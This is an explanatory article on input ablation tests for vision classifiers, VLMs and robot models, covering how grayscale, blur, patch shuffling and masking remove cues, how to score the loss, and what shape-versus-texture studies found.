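# Input ablation tests for vision models: which visual cues a model relies on, and which a robustness defence has removed

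## What is an input ablation test?

An input ablation test removes some of the information from the images a vision model receives and measures how much worse the model does without it. In the simplest version, you measure an image classifier's accuracy on a set of colour photographs, then convert the same photographs to grayscale and measure it again. The drop in accuracy is the effect of removing colour.

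Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, ran this test on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. The photographs fell into sixteen everyday categories, such as airplane, knife and oven. A ResNet50, a standard convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image), named the right category for 95.4% of the colour photographs. In grayscale it kept 92.4% of that accuracy, or about 88% correct. Human volunteers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, kept 99.9% of theirs. So the network relied a little on colour that people could do without. The 95.4% slightly overstates the network's accuracy, since the team mostly picked photographs that a ResNet50 already classified with high confidence.

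Colour is one *cue*, meaning a kind of visual information that a model could use. Texture, shape, background and individual object parts are others. *Reliance* on a cue is the degree to which a model's performance depends on that cue being present. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a version of this for a single picture. A classifier computes a raw score for every category and then picks the highest. Take the score z of the winning category c on the original image x, and subtract the score that the same category gets on a copy with the cue q removed:

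Δ = z_c(x) − z_c(x without q)

A positive Δ means that the classifier relied on the cue for that picture. Its answer may well stay the same when the cue is removed, because a category can lose a lot of support and still score highest. A test that only counts correct answers therefore detects this reliance only when the loss is big enough to change the answer.

*Invariance* means that a model's output stays the same when a cue changes or disappears. Whether this is desirable depends on the task. A model that recognises mugs should ignore changes in lighting, but a model that sorts tomatoes needs to use colour. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets that Wang and Lu use, bird categories correlate with land or water backgrounds, so a model can do well by relying on the background. One way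 to detect this is to remove the background and check whether the score falls.

The idea goes back to the early years of deep vision networks, when one worry was that a network might be recognising an object's usual surroundings instead of the object. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the network predicted "tennis ball" if a ball in the same picture stayed visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to lettering, but the classification suffered most when the square covered a wheel. Looking at that feature alone would not have revealed the wheel's importance. The paper shows three pictures of this kind, which illustrate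 how an occlusion test works but are far too few to establish how the network behaves in general. Later tests average over hundreds or thousands of images.

The same test works on any model that takes images, but the measure depends on the model's output. A *classifier* takes an image and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and a text question or instruction, and answers in text. To score VLMs, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, use multiple-choice questions and extract the option that the model picked. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained two VLAs for their robot arm that also take in the robot's own state and produce movements in chunks of 50 steps.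 The natural measure for a VLA is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task, and this takes the place of accuracy in everything below.

### Other things called ablation

The word "ablation" covers several practices. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, trace it to Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who proposed removing components from a complex system to find out what each one contributes. Most machine-learning papers now use "ablation study" for something similar, in which the developers of a new method leave out one ingredient at a time, usually retrain, and report how much worse the result is, often to justify including that ingredient. Zeiler and Fergus also did this, in the same paper as the gray square. They deleted layers from an existing network design and trained each reduced version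 from scratch. Without two of the fully connected layers near the output, error rose from 40.5% to 44.8%; without those and two of the middle layers, it rose to 71.3%. Such results help people design networks, but they don't show which part of a photograph a trained network uses.

Researchers can also leave the image intact and damage the trained network instead, much as neuroscientists learn from brain lesions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common techniques: set a group of internal activations to zero, replace them with an average, add noise to them, or swap in the values from a different input.

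Sharma (2026) ran both input and internal ablations on one aircraft classifier in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma first used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks activations down into recurring patterns, to find internal features that responded to things like landing gear or cockpit windows. For the input ablation, Sharma blurred the patch of the photograph where a feature was most active. For the internal ablation, Sharma left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero. The controls were blurring a random patch and zeroing a random feature. Blurring the landing gear also removes any other information the model was using from that patch, which zeroing the feature leaves in place.

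Corruption benchmarks are the tests most similar to input ablation, and the easiest to confuse with it, because they use some of the same image operations. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The newer benchmark by Saxena and colleagues has 49 kinds of alteration, including grayscale conversion.

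An input ablation test has a different purpose from a corruption benchmark. People run a corruption benchmark to find out how well a model will hold up in bad conditions, so they choose damage that might plausibly occur, summarise the results across many kinds of damage, and treat a high score as good. In an ablation test, the experimenter chooses an operation because it removes a particular cue, and keeps the results for each cue separate. A high score needs interpreting, because a model that does as well in grayscale as in colour may be very good at recognising shapes or may have lost the ability to tell colours apart, and its grayscale score would be the same in both cases.

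Saliency maps are heatmaps laid over an image to mark the regions that most influenced a prediction. Many are computed from gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to tiny changes in the pixels, without removing anything from the image. Sharma points out that heat over a fuselage shows where the evidence was, but not whether the model used the geometry, the markings or something merely correlated with them. Testing the model on grayscale images would at least separate its use of colour from its use of shape.

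The two overlap, though. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) groups many explanation methods into one family because they all simulate the removal of features and measure the effect. LIME, the case study in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), switches regions of an image on and off and scores each region by its relevance to the prediction, so its heatmap summarises many small input ablations on one image.

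Cue-conflict tests, by contrast, combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a boat's outline with a chair's texture, and record which category the model picks. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a preference, meaning which cue the model follows when the two indicate different categories. A model can favour texture in this test and still classify ordinary photographs well after their texture has been smoothed away.

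### Putting a number on the loss

A_full is the accuracy on the full images, A_red is the accuracy on the reduced ones, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. Three measures are common.

- Drop = A_full − A_red
- Retained accuracy = A_red / A_full
- Chance-corrected retention = (A_red − c) / (A_full − c)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on full images and 0.60 on reduced ones, in a ten-option task where guessing scores 0.10. The drop is 0.20, and retained accuracy is 0.60 divided by 0.80, or 0.75. Chance-corrected retention subtracts the 0.10 from both scores before dividing, which gives 0.50 divided by 0.70, or about 0.71.

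The correction makes little difference in that example, but it matters a lot when guessing alone would earn most of a model's score. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a VLM with and without the images on two benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Retained accuracy was almost identical, at 0.83 and 0.85, which would suggest that the images barely matter on either benchmark, but the correction lowered it to 0.27 and 0.66. These numbers imply that guessing alone would have earned about three quarters of the model's full score on BLINK and a bit over half on MathVerse. Guessing could therefore match most of the accuracy the model kept on BLINK. The 0.27 is a less certain estimate, though, because when full accuracy is close to chance, the denominator is small and a little noise in either score changes the result a lot.

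Ratios also don't show how accurate a model was to begin with. In the grayscale test by Burgert and colleagues, a network called EfficientNet kept 98.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet50 kept 92.4%. But EfficientNet started at 85.6% accuracy, so it still got fewer grayscale pictures right, about 84% against the ResNet50's 88%. Ratios can differ even between models with the same architecture. A second ResNet50 in the same study, trained with a more modern recipe, kept 94.8%, and the one that Jiang and colleagues tested on a similar set of photographs kept 87.6%.

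Random guessing can also be the wrong floor, because a VLM can often beat chance from the wording of a question alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore use accuracy with no image as the floor. They call the difference between this and accuracy with the original images *visual gain*, and they express each drop as a share of it. One of their models, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 31.5% on the exam-style benchmark MMMU-Pro with images and 24.4% without, a visual gain of 7.1 points. Guessing among ten options would give 10%. The worst alteration lowered the model's score by 7.4 points, slightly more than its entire visual gain.

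The size of an accuracy drop does not show what caused it. According to Jiang and colleagues, a drop reflects both the model's reliance on a cue and the amount of useful information the operation destroyed. The pixels used as filler can also cause errors, an effect that Jain and colleagues call missingness bias.

### Reduced images in training, in testing, or in both

The tests described so far remove information from the test images given to a trained model, which shows what that model uses. Removing information during training addresses a different question, and it is easy to run one experiment and mistakenly report its result as an answer to the other question.

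Training and testing a new model on grayscale photographs mostly measures how much of the information needed for the task remains in the data without colour. For example, a classifier trained in colour might see its score fall from 0.90 to 0.60 in grayscale, while another trained in grayscale from the start reaches 0.88. The task can be done almost as well without colour, even though the original model relied on it. A method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") similarly retrains copies of a model on images with some pixels blacked out. However, retraining produces a different model, which may not rely on the same cues as the one someone plans to deploy. Jain and colleagues retrained a convolutional network with half of the patches removed from each training image, and found that it behaved quite differently from the original when patches were missing.

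Researchers can also train a model on reduced images and then test it on full ones, which shows what the model learned from the missing part. Ye and colleagues did this with geometry problems and an existing three-billion-parameter VLM, which they trained further by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. In some runs, they replaced every training image with a blank gray canvas. They tested each version with and without the real images, so their results allow a comparison of all three designs. The accuracies given here are the starting model's score plus the reported gain.

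| Further training | Tested with the real image | Tested with a gray canvas |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.175 | 0.090 |
| With real images | 0.413 | 0.109 |
| With gray canvases | 0.300 | 0.104 |

The model trained with real images falls from 0.413 to 0.109 when the test images are removed, so it clearly uses them. Training and testing on gray canvases gives 0.104, so this training could exploit little in the question texts alone. A model trained further without any images scores 0.300 when tested with them, 0.125 more than before that training. This gain is about half of the 0.238 that training with real images brought, and in a larger model the share was nearly four fifths. Much of the improvement therefore did not come from anything in the training images, even though the improved model needs an image at test time to show it.

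The starting model had already learned to handle images, and Ye and colleagues kept its vision component frozen, so the experiment concerns only the last stage of training. The result also depends on the task. For plots where a correct answer required finding a particular point, training on gray canvases produced essentially none of the gain.

### How a defence can pass by ignoring a cue

Many robustness defences also work by changing the training images. *Data augmentation* means training on randomly altered copies of images so that the model tolerates the alterations. At each step, the training code alters an image using random settings but leaves the correct answer unchanged. A common kind is colour jitter. In the broadest version that Watanabe and colleagues tried, hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction around the colour wheel, and saturation could fall to zero or quadruple,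 so a red ball might turn green, blue or grey. Training on enough of these images can teach a model to ignore colour.

*Adversarial training* replaces the random draw with a hostile one. For each training image, an inner search looks for the alteration that causes the most error within a set limit. An outer step then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce the error on that altered image. In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average, over all training images x with correct outputs y, of

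max over φ in Φ of L( f_w( T(x; φ) ), y )

Here T applies the alteration φ to the image, f_w is the model, L measures its error, and Φ is the set of permitted alterations. Without a limit on the alterations, the search could blank out the picture. The contrast with augmentation follows Hendrycks and Dietterich's distinction between a model's average accuracy under common kinds of damage and its accuracy under the worst small change tailored to that model. An exact inner search takes too much compute for a large robot model, so Watanabe and colleagues approximate it with random draws from a wide range, which makes the procedure a form of augmentation in practice.

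Under either kind of training, the model must give the same output before and after the alteration. It can learn to use the cue well despite the alteration, for example by recognising red under a blue lamp, or it can stop using the cue. A model whose output depends on shape alone is invariant to every colour attack. Ignoring the cue is probably also easier to learn.

If the test tasks can be solved without colour, a defence can remove a model's use of colour and still look successful, because accuracy on clean images holds up and accuracy on attacked images rises. The damage appears only on a *cue-dependent task*, one that no model can solve above chance without the cue, such as picking the red ball from two balls of identical shape. A grayscale test helped Watanabe and colleagues find roughly this problem in a robot model.

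Some defences do not make a model rely less on colour. *The Shape of Events* (2026) includes an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier that scored about 13 points below the undefended baseline on grayscale photographs. A model that had learned to do without colour would be unlikely to score so much lower. Some of the gap may come from lower overall accuracy, because the comparison is between two models on the same grayscale photographs, not between one model's scores with and without colour.

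## How do grayscale, blurring, shuffling and masking each remove a cue?

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue that usually run from 0 to 255. The operations in this section change these numbers or move the pixels. Shape, texture and colour overlap in real photographs, so no operation removes one cue without affecting the others.

### Colour

Grayscale conversion replaces the three numbers with a single brightness value. The usual formula gives green the most weight and blue the least, to match the sensitivity of human vision. A study of road cracks, *Impact of Image Preprocessing and Crack Type Distribution on YOLOv8-Based Road Crack*, gives it as

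Gray = 0.2989 R + 0.5870 G + 0.1140 B

A bright red, (200, 0, 0), and a darker green, (0, 102, 0), both become gray level 60, because 0.2989 × 200 = 59.8 and 0.5870 × 102 = 59.9. If two otherwise identical balls had these colours, no model could tell them apart in grayscale. Most pairs of colours don't match this closely. Pure red, (255, 0, 0), becomes 76 and pure green, (0, 255, 0), becomes 150, so a model could still find the red ball by picking the darker one. An experimenter who wants grayscale to make a colour task impossible has to match the grays or vary the brightness of the objects at random.

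The grayscale formula determines which colours become the same shade. In *Color-to-Grayscale*, Kanan and Cottrell (2012) compared thirteen conversions. The standard weighted sum lost most of the colour contrast in an Ishihara plate, a colour-blindness test with a number made of coloured dots. Taking the largest of the three colour channels preserved that contrast, but turned a panel of fully saturated colours into one uniform shade. The conversion also affected recognition accuracy, especially with few training images and varied lighting. Their systems used hand-designed image features, so the size of the effect may not carry over to neural networks. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, a study of deep learning on tissue slides, also found clear differences in brightness and contrast between conversions. A grayscale result is hard to reproduce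 unless the experimenter reports the formula.

Networks trained on colour images expect three channels, so experimenters normally copy the gray value into all three, as *The Shape of Events* did.

Channel shuffling reorders the red, green and blue channels of the whole image. A yellow banana might turn cyan or magenta. Objects that differed in colour still differ, so the operation removes familiar colours but keeps colour contrast. It also changes brightness. A red pixel of (200, 0, 0) has a gray value of 60, which becomes 117 if the 200 moves to the green channel and 23 if it moves to blue. One of the six possible orders is the original, so code that picks an order at random leaves about a sixth of the images unchanged unless it excludes that case.

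Hue rotation works on a different description of colour, called HSV, in which each pixel has a hue (an angle on the colour wheel), a saturation and a value (its largest channel). The operation adds an angle θ to every hue:

H′ = (H + θ) mod 360°

Rotating hue by 180° turns red into cyan. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies this rotation inside a chosen region as a colour-only edit, because it preserves saturation and value and largely preserves edges and texture. But it can change grayscale brightness, which is 76 for pure red and 179 for pure cyan. It also introduces wrong colours, which may mislead a model more than missing colours would. The effect also depends on the angle. The undefended classifier in *The Shape of Events* lost accuracy sharply at some angles, and the paper's summary score averages over ten angles.

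### Texture and fine detail

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down gets a weight proportional to

exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²)

so nearby pixels count most. The kernel width k sets how many pixels enter the average, and σ sets how fast the weights fall. Blur removes fine grain such as fur or weave, and small objects and lettering go with it. Large areas of colour survive, while outlines soften.

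The kernel width k and the standard deviation σ together determine the blur. With σ = 2, pixels more than five steps away have about 1% of the central weight or less, so widening the kernel beyond 11 pixels changes almost nothing. Width matters much more in the blur that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, use to hide parts of images. Their kernel is 49 pixels wide with σ = 100, so a pixel 24 steps to the side still has 97% of the central weight. That is practically a box blur, which weights every pixel in the window equally. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that the Pillow image library takes a single setting, the blur radius.

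The bilateral filter adds a second factor to each weight. For a neighbour at distance d whose colour differs from the central pixel's by Δ, the weight is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−Δ² / 2σ_c²)

In a photo of a dark dog against pale grass, the filter averages out the small variations within the fur. It gives little weight to pixels on the other side of the dog's outline because their colour is very different, so the outline stays fairly sharp. For the same reason, it tends to keep strongly contrasting patterns like a zebra's stripes, which are texture by most definitions.

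Frequency filters start with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. A low-pass filter deletes the fine waves, a high-pass filter deletes the broad ones, and an inverse transform rebuilds the image. High-pass filtering removes gradual shading and large areas of colour but leaves both edges and texture. Low-pass filtering has much the same effect as Gaussian blur, but an abrupt cutoff also leaves ripples beside strong edges. The filters can't cleanly separate texture from shape, because a sharp outline also needs fine waves. Adding noise within one frequency band is a related test, but the noise obscures the original signal instead of deleting it, and may also mislead the model.

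### Layout

Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. On images 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a dog's whole head. Burgert and colleagues treat this as removing global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of parts. A 6 × 6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide and also cuts through many of the parts, so they treat it as removing local shape. Patch rotation turns each patch in place, so the rough layout survives, but lines no longer continue from one patch to the next.

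Shuffling patches preserves the colour and fine texture inside each one, which can carry a lot of information. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* trained classifiers to recognise the source of generated images and retrained them on shuffled versions. Accuracy was 99.43% with patches 32 pixels wide and 92.49% with patches 8 pixels wide. Because the classifiers were retrained, these figures measure the information left in the shuffled images.

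Shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet, and can put a piece of sky in the middle of an animal. To measure the effect of the false edges, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders of a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original, which gave an intact picture with grid lines over it. On an 8 × 8 grid, their standard ResNet50 scored 0.540 with the lines alone and 0.069 with full shuffling. They concluded that false edges don't explain the whole effect, which seems right for this network. But the lines could account for most of the small loss in the ResNet50 trained with a more modern recipe, which scored 0.870 with lines and 0.837 with shuffling on a 4 × 4 grid. The control is imperfect because the lines also interrupt some real outlines.

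Jiang and colleagues avoid block edges by using grid distortion, which smoothly stretches and squeezes the image. At the setting they report, it also lowered two measures of texture by nearly a fifth as a side effect.

### Regions and whole images

Masking hides a chosen part of an image. Tokas and colleagues write it as

x̃ = M · fill(x) + (1 − M) · x

where M is 1 for pixels inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The pixels outside stay exactly as they were. The difficulty is choosing the fill, because an image has no empty value and the model will process whatever the experimenter puts there.

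Masking a region with solid black removes its colour and structure but leaves a flat patch with hard borders. It also barely changes dark hair or feathers, so Tokas and colleagues offer white as an alternative. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that filling with an average colour barely changes pixels already close to that average. Random noise avoids the flatness but adds grain. Blurring the region makes the patch less conspicuous, but a heavily blurred red ball is still a red patch. Blurred noise is smooth and contains nothing from the original region.

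Other fills are meant to make the hole hard to notice. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) favours inpainting because ordinary masks produce images unlike anything in the training data. But Balasubramanian and Feizi warn in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the generator may well paint another snout.

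The best way to fill a masked region depends on the purpose. *Semantic Flip* (2026) used masked images to train a system to refuse questions about objects it couldn't see. Inpainting worked best. Filling with the image's average colour scored about 2.5 points lower on F1, which balances missed refusals against unnecessary ones, and filling with noise scored about 6.5 points lower. These scores compare the fills as training material, so the best one may not be the one that removes an object most cleanly.

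The outline of a mask can also reveal what it hides, since a black region shaped like sunglasses still looks a lot like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi control for this by cutting the mask into four quarters and moving each to the opposite corner, so that it hides an equal area but has a meaningless outline.

Masks can also ignore object boundaries. *RECAP* (2026) divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid, roughly matching the pieces its vision-language models process, and turns a random 10% or 30% of the squares gray. Shi and colleagues instead hide everything except a circle with a radius of 40 pixels, which they move across the image six pixels at a time. They do this because hiding a dog's face may have little effect if the model can use the legs and tail instead, even if the face alone would have been enough. Smaller circles locate the evidence more precisely, but if they are too small,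 the model can't recognise anything.

A blank canvas is a mask over the whole image. *Mask What Matters* (2026) gives the image's average colour as one possible fill, but this fill still carries a little information, since a bluish average might suggest sea or sky. A fixed gray avoids that. A common mistake in the code is to overlook normalisation. Most pipelines subtract an average from each channel and divide by a standard deviation before the network receives the image. Setting pixels to zero makes them black before this step, but the average colour of the dataset after it. To get black after normalisation, the fill has to be −mean/std in each channel.

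### Checking what an operation removed

An operation may not have the effect its name suggests, so Burgert and colleagues measured the effects of several operations on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures for texture and two for shape, each comparing a grayscale version of the original, x, with its altered copy, x̂.

- Local variance (LV) is the average variation in brightness within small windows of 11 × 11 pixels. The score is min(1, V(x̂)/V(x)), where V is that average.
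- High-frequency energy (HFE) is the share of the image's Fourier energy in its finer waves. The score is min(1, H(x̂)/H(x)), where H is that share.
- Edge similarity (ESSIM) compares maps of edge strength from the two images, using a standard index of structural similarity called SSIM.
- Gradient correlation (GC) is the correlation between the brightness changes in the two images, calculated horizontally and vertically and then averaged.

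The texture score is the mean of LV and HFE, and the shape score is the mean of ESSIM and GC. An unaltered image scores 1 on both. An ideal texture ablation would score 0 for texture and 1 for shape, and an ideal shape ablation would do the reverse.

| Operation | Setting | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local means (averages similar-looking patches) | 11-pixel windows | 0.706 | 0.797 |
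| Bilateral filter | 11-pixel kernel | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Median filter (takes the middle value) | 11-pixel kernel | 0.357 | 0.506 |
| Gaussian blur | 11-pixel kernel, σ = 2 | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Box blur | 11-pixel kernel | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| Patch rotation | 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| Patch shuffling | 6 × 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |

Box blur removes the most texture, but it also removes nearly two thirds of the shape score, so a drop in a model's accuracy under box blur could come from either loss. The bilateral filter isolates texture better, lowering the texture score by 0.479 and the shape score by only 0.204. Its ratio of texture lost to shape lost is about 2.3, compared with 1.9 for Gaussian blur and 1.3 for box blur, and the three ranked in the same order when the team varied the kernel from 5 to 15 pixels. However, more than half of the texture score remains after bilateral filtering,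 so a model that does well on the filtered images may still be using texture. Gaussian blur is the better choice for a more demanding test.

Shuffling and rotation get perfect texture scores, but both texture measures stop at 1, so they can't register the extra fine detail that false edges add. The shape measures compare the images position by position. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, its shape scores fell substantially, although the object was as recognisable as before. Some of the low shape score for patch shuffling must likewise come from moving intact pieces.

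None of the four measures covers colour. Jiang and colleagues found that all four stayed above 0.99 after grayscale conversion, which fits the aim of removing only colour. But if they also calculated the scores on grayscale versions of the images, that result was almost guaranteed.

Masks need a different check. Tokas and colleagues use a separate vision-language model that represents images and phrases as vectors, or lists of numbers. They subtract the masked image's vector from the original's and choose the fill that makes this difference point closest to the direction of the concept, such as "smiling". The check depends on how well that model represents the concept. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* instead trained a network to find the filled-in pixels. The worse the network does, the less the fill reveals about where the mask was.

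### Strength curves

Most of these operations have a strength setting, and testing only one setting can be misleading. Suppose two classifiers each keep 95% of their accuracy with a 5-pixel blur and both fall to chance with a 41-pixel blur, but with a 15-pixel blur one keeps 85% and the other 50%. Testing only at 5 or 41 pixels would miss this difference. A strength curve plots retained accuracy against the setting, starting at 1 for the unaltered image. With blur, the curve drops early if the model relies on the finest detail and stays flat for longer if it doesn't. Once accuracy falls to chance, stronger settings add no information.

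The curves of two models can also cross. In *The Shape of Events*, a classifier that had learned to depend on edges withstood mild pixelation, which replaces each small block of pixels with a single colour, but kept less of its accuracy than the ordinary classifier under severe pixelation. This is probably because small blocks remove texture but leave outlines readable, while large blocks break the outlines too. A texture test therefore gradually becomes a shape test at high strength. Plotting the texture and shape scores alongside accuracy helps show where this starts.

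The strength settings on the horizontal axis also need careful reading. For Gaussian blur, Burgert and colleagues raised σ together with the kernel, from 0.66 at 5 pixels to 2.33 at 15, because widening the kernel at a fixed σ soon stops adding blur. The effect of a given kernel also depends on image size, since 11 pixels is about 5% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 1% of a 1,100-pixel one. Shuffling strength can be reported as a grid number, where a higher value means smaller patches and more damage, or as a patch size in pixels, where a higher value means less damage. Grayscale has no strength setting in these studies, though an experimenter could blend the colour and gray versions in different proportions.

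Kernel width and grid size have no common unit, so comparing a blur curve directly with a shuffling curve doesn't show which cue a model needs more. Jiang and colleagues propose a shared scale, the Semantic Degradation Index. They describe every image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and find the combinations that best separate the categories in the unaltered photographs. J is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories, and

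SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

An SDI of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before, and higher values mean the operation destroyed more of what distinguished them. Experimenters can compare a blur and a distortion with the same SDI. However, the measurements behind the SDI may miss information that a network uses.

### The operations side by side

| Operation | Main cue removed | Side effects and leftovers |
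|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Hue and saturation | Brightness can still separate colours; the formula matters |
| Channel shuffling | Familiar colours | Keeps colour contrast; changes brightness |
| Hue rotation | Familiar colours | Adds wrong colours; results vary with the angle |
| Gaussian or box blur | Fine texture | Softens outlines; erases small objects |
| Bilateral filter | Low-contrast texture | Keeps strong patterns and much other texture |
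| Low-pass filter | Fine detail | Softens outlines; can add ripples |
| High-pass filter | Shading and broad areas of colour | Keeps edges and texture together |
| Patch shuffling | Arrangement of parts | Adds false edges; mixes object and background |
| Patch rotation | Continuous outlines | Adds false edges; keeps the rough layout |
| Grid distortion | Outline geometry | Removes some texture |
| Region mask | Content of one region | Outline and fill can inform or mislead the model |
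| Blank canvas | All image content | An average-colour fill keeps the overall tint |

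## What do the tests show about shape, texture and colour in image classifiers?

Until about 2018, the usual explanation was that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole shapes. Some results suggested that networks might not need shape at all. One network could only examine patches 9 pixels wide, enough to show fur or feathers but not the outline of an animal. Its top five predictions still included the right ImageNet category, out of 1,000, 70% of the time.

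### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or on texture. They first removed cues from pictures. People and four networks recognised almost all of the originals and the grayscale copies, but the networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. This gap was hard to interpret because the networks had trained only on photographs and might fail on any drawing, whatever cues they normally used.

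The team therefore made images that looked more like photographs but contained two conflicting cues. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. Their starting material was 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, all of which the four networks classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 combinations across sixteen categories. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of sixteen icons. The score compares the number of answers that matched the shape with the number that matched the texture:

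shape preference = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People scored 95.9%, while the networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The team concluded that ImageNet-trained networks classify objects mainly by local texture, whereas people use shape.

The cause seemed to be the training data. The team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images scored 81% for shape. Training on the repainted and original images together also lowered the average error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. The team attributed such gains to the shape-based representation, and other researchers developed more ways to push networks towards shape. But Burgert and colleagues cite later work suggesting that repainted training images can improve robustness whether or not they increase shape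 preference.

### Objections to the images

Burgert and colleagues have three objections to the experiment. The first is that the textures carried other cues. A boat given a chair's texture also takes on the chair's colours and recognisable pieces of its outline, so a network that classifies it as a chair may be using either of those. Geirhos and colleagues' choice of textures supports this objection. For animals they used skin or fur, but for many manufactured objects they used photographs crowded with copies of the object, so the "bottle" texture was full of small bottles.

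The second objection is that style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks pool evidence from across the image, so the texture had an advantage simply because it covered more area. This explanation fits one of the original control experiments, in which Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture preference was weaker on these images, but the team considered them harder to interpret because they separate texture from shape less clearly.

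The third objection is that the icons participants clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, but the participants still leaned towards shape. The icons therefore probably don't fully explain why people favoured shape, though this control doesn't rule out some influence if those participants used the same icons.

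Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. Participants identified 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures, so people may have favoured shape partly because they could not recognise many of the textures.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the score because it ignores images where the network matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same 80% shape preference as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. This is a practical problem because networks often match neither. When the team let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any of their usual categories, the answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%.

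Their replacement test uses separate pictures for each cue, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged patches from inside an object for texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The team chose ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and used a different scoring formula, so the new figure is not a neutral estimate of how networks treat ordinary objects.

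### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict and measured how much accuracy survived when they suppressed each cue. They prepared five versions of their 800 photographs, 50 from each of the sixteen categories:

- the original
- a 3 × 3 patch shuffle, to disrupt global shape
- a 6 × 6 patch shuffle, to disrupt local shape
- a bilateral filter, to reduce texture
- a grayscale copy

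Twenty people took part. Each saw every photograph once, in a randomly chosen version, and groups of five together covered all the versions. A burst of visual noise followed each brief image to limit further processing. Participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names, which avoided the problem with the icons, or clicked "not clear". The team inserted an attention check every 100 trials.

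The table gives each network's retained accuracy on the same images. The modern ResNet50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained for longer and with more data augmentation. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and this version uses a transformer, an architecture that can relate any part of an image to any other.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Grayscale |
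|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| Modern ResNet50 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

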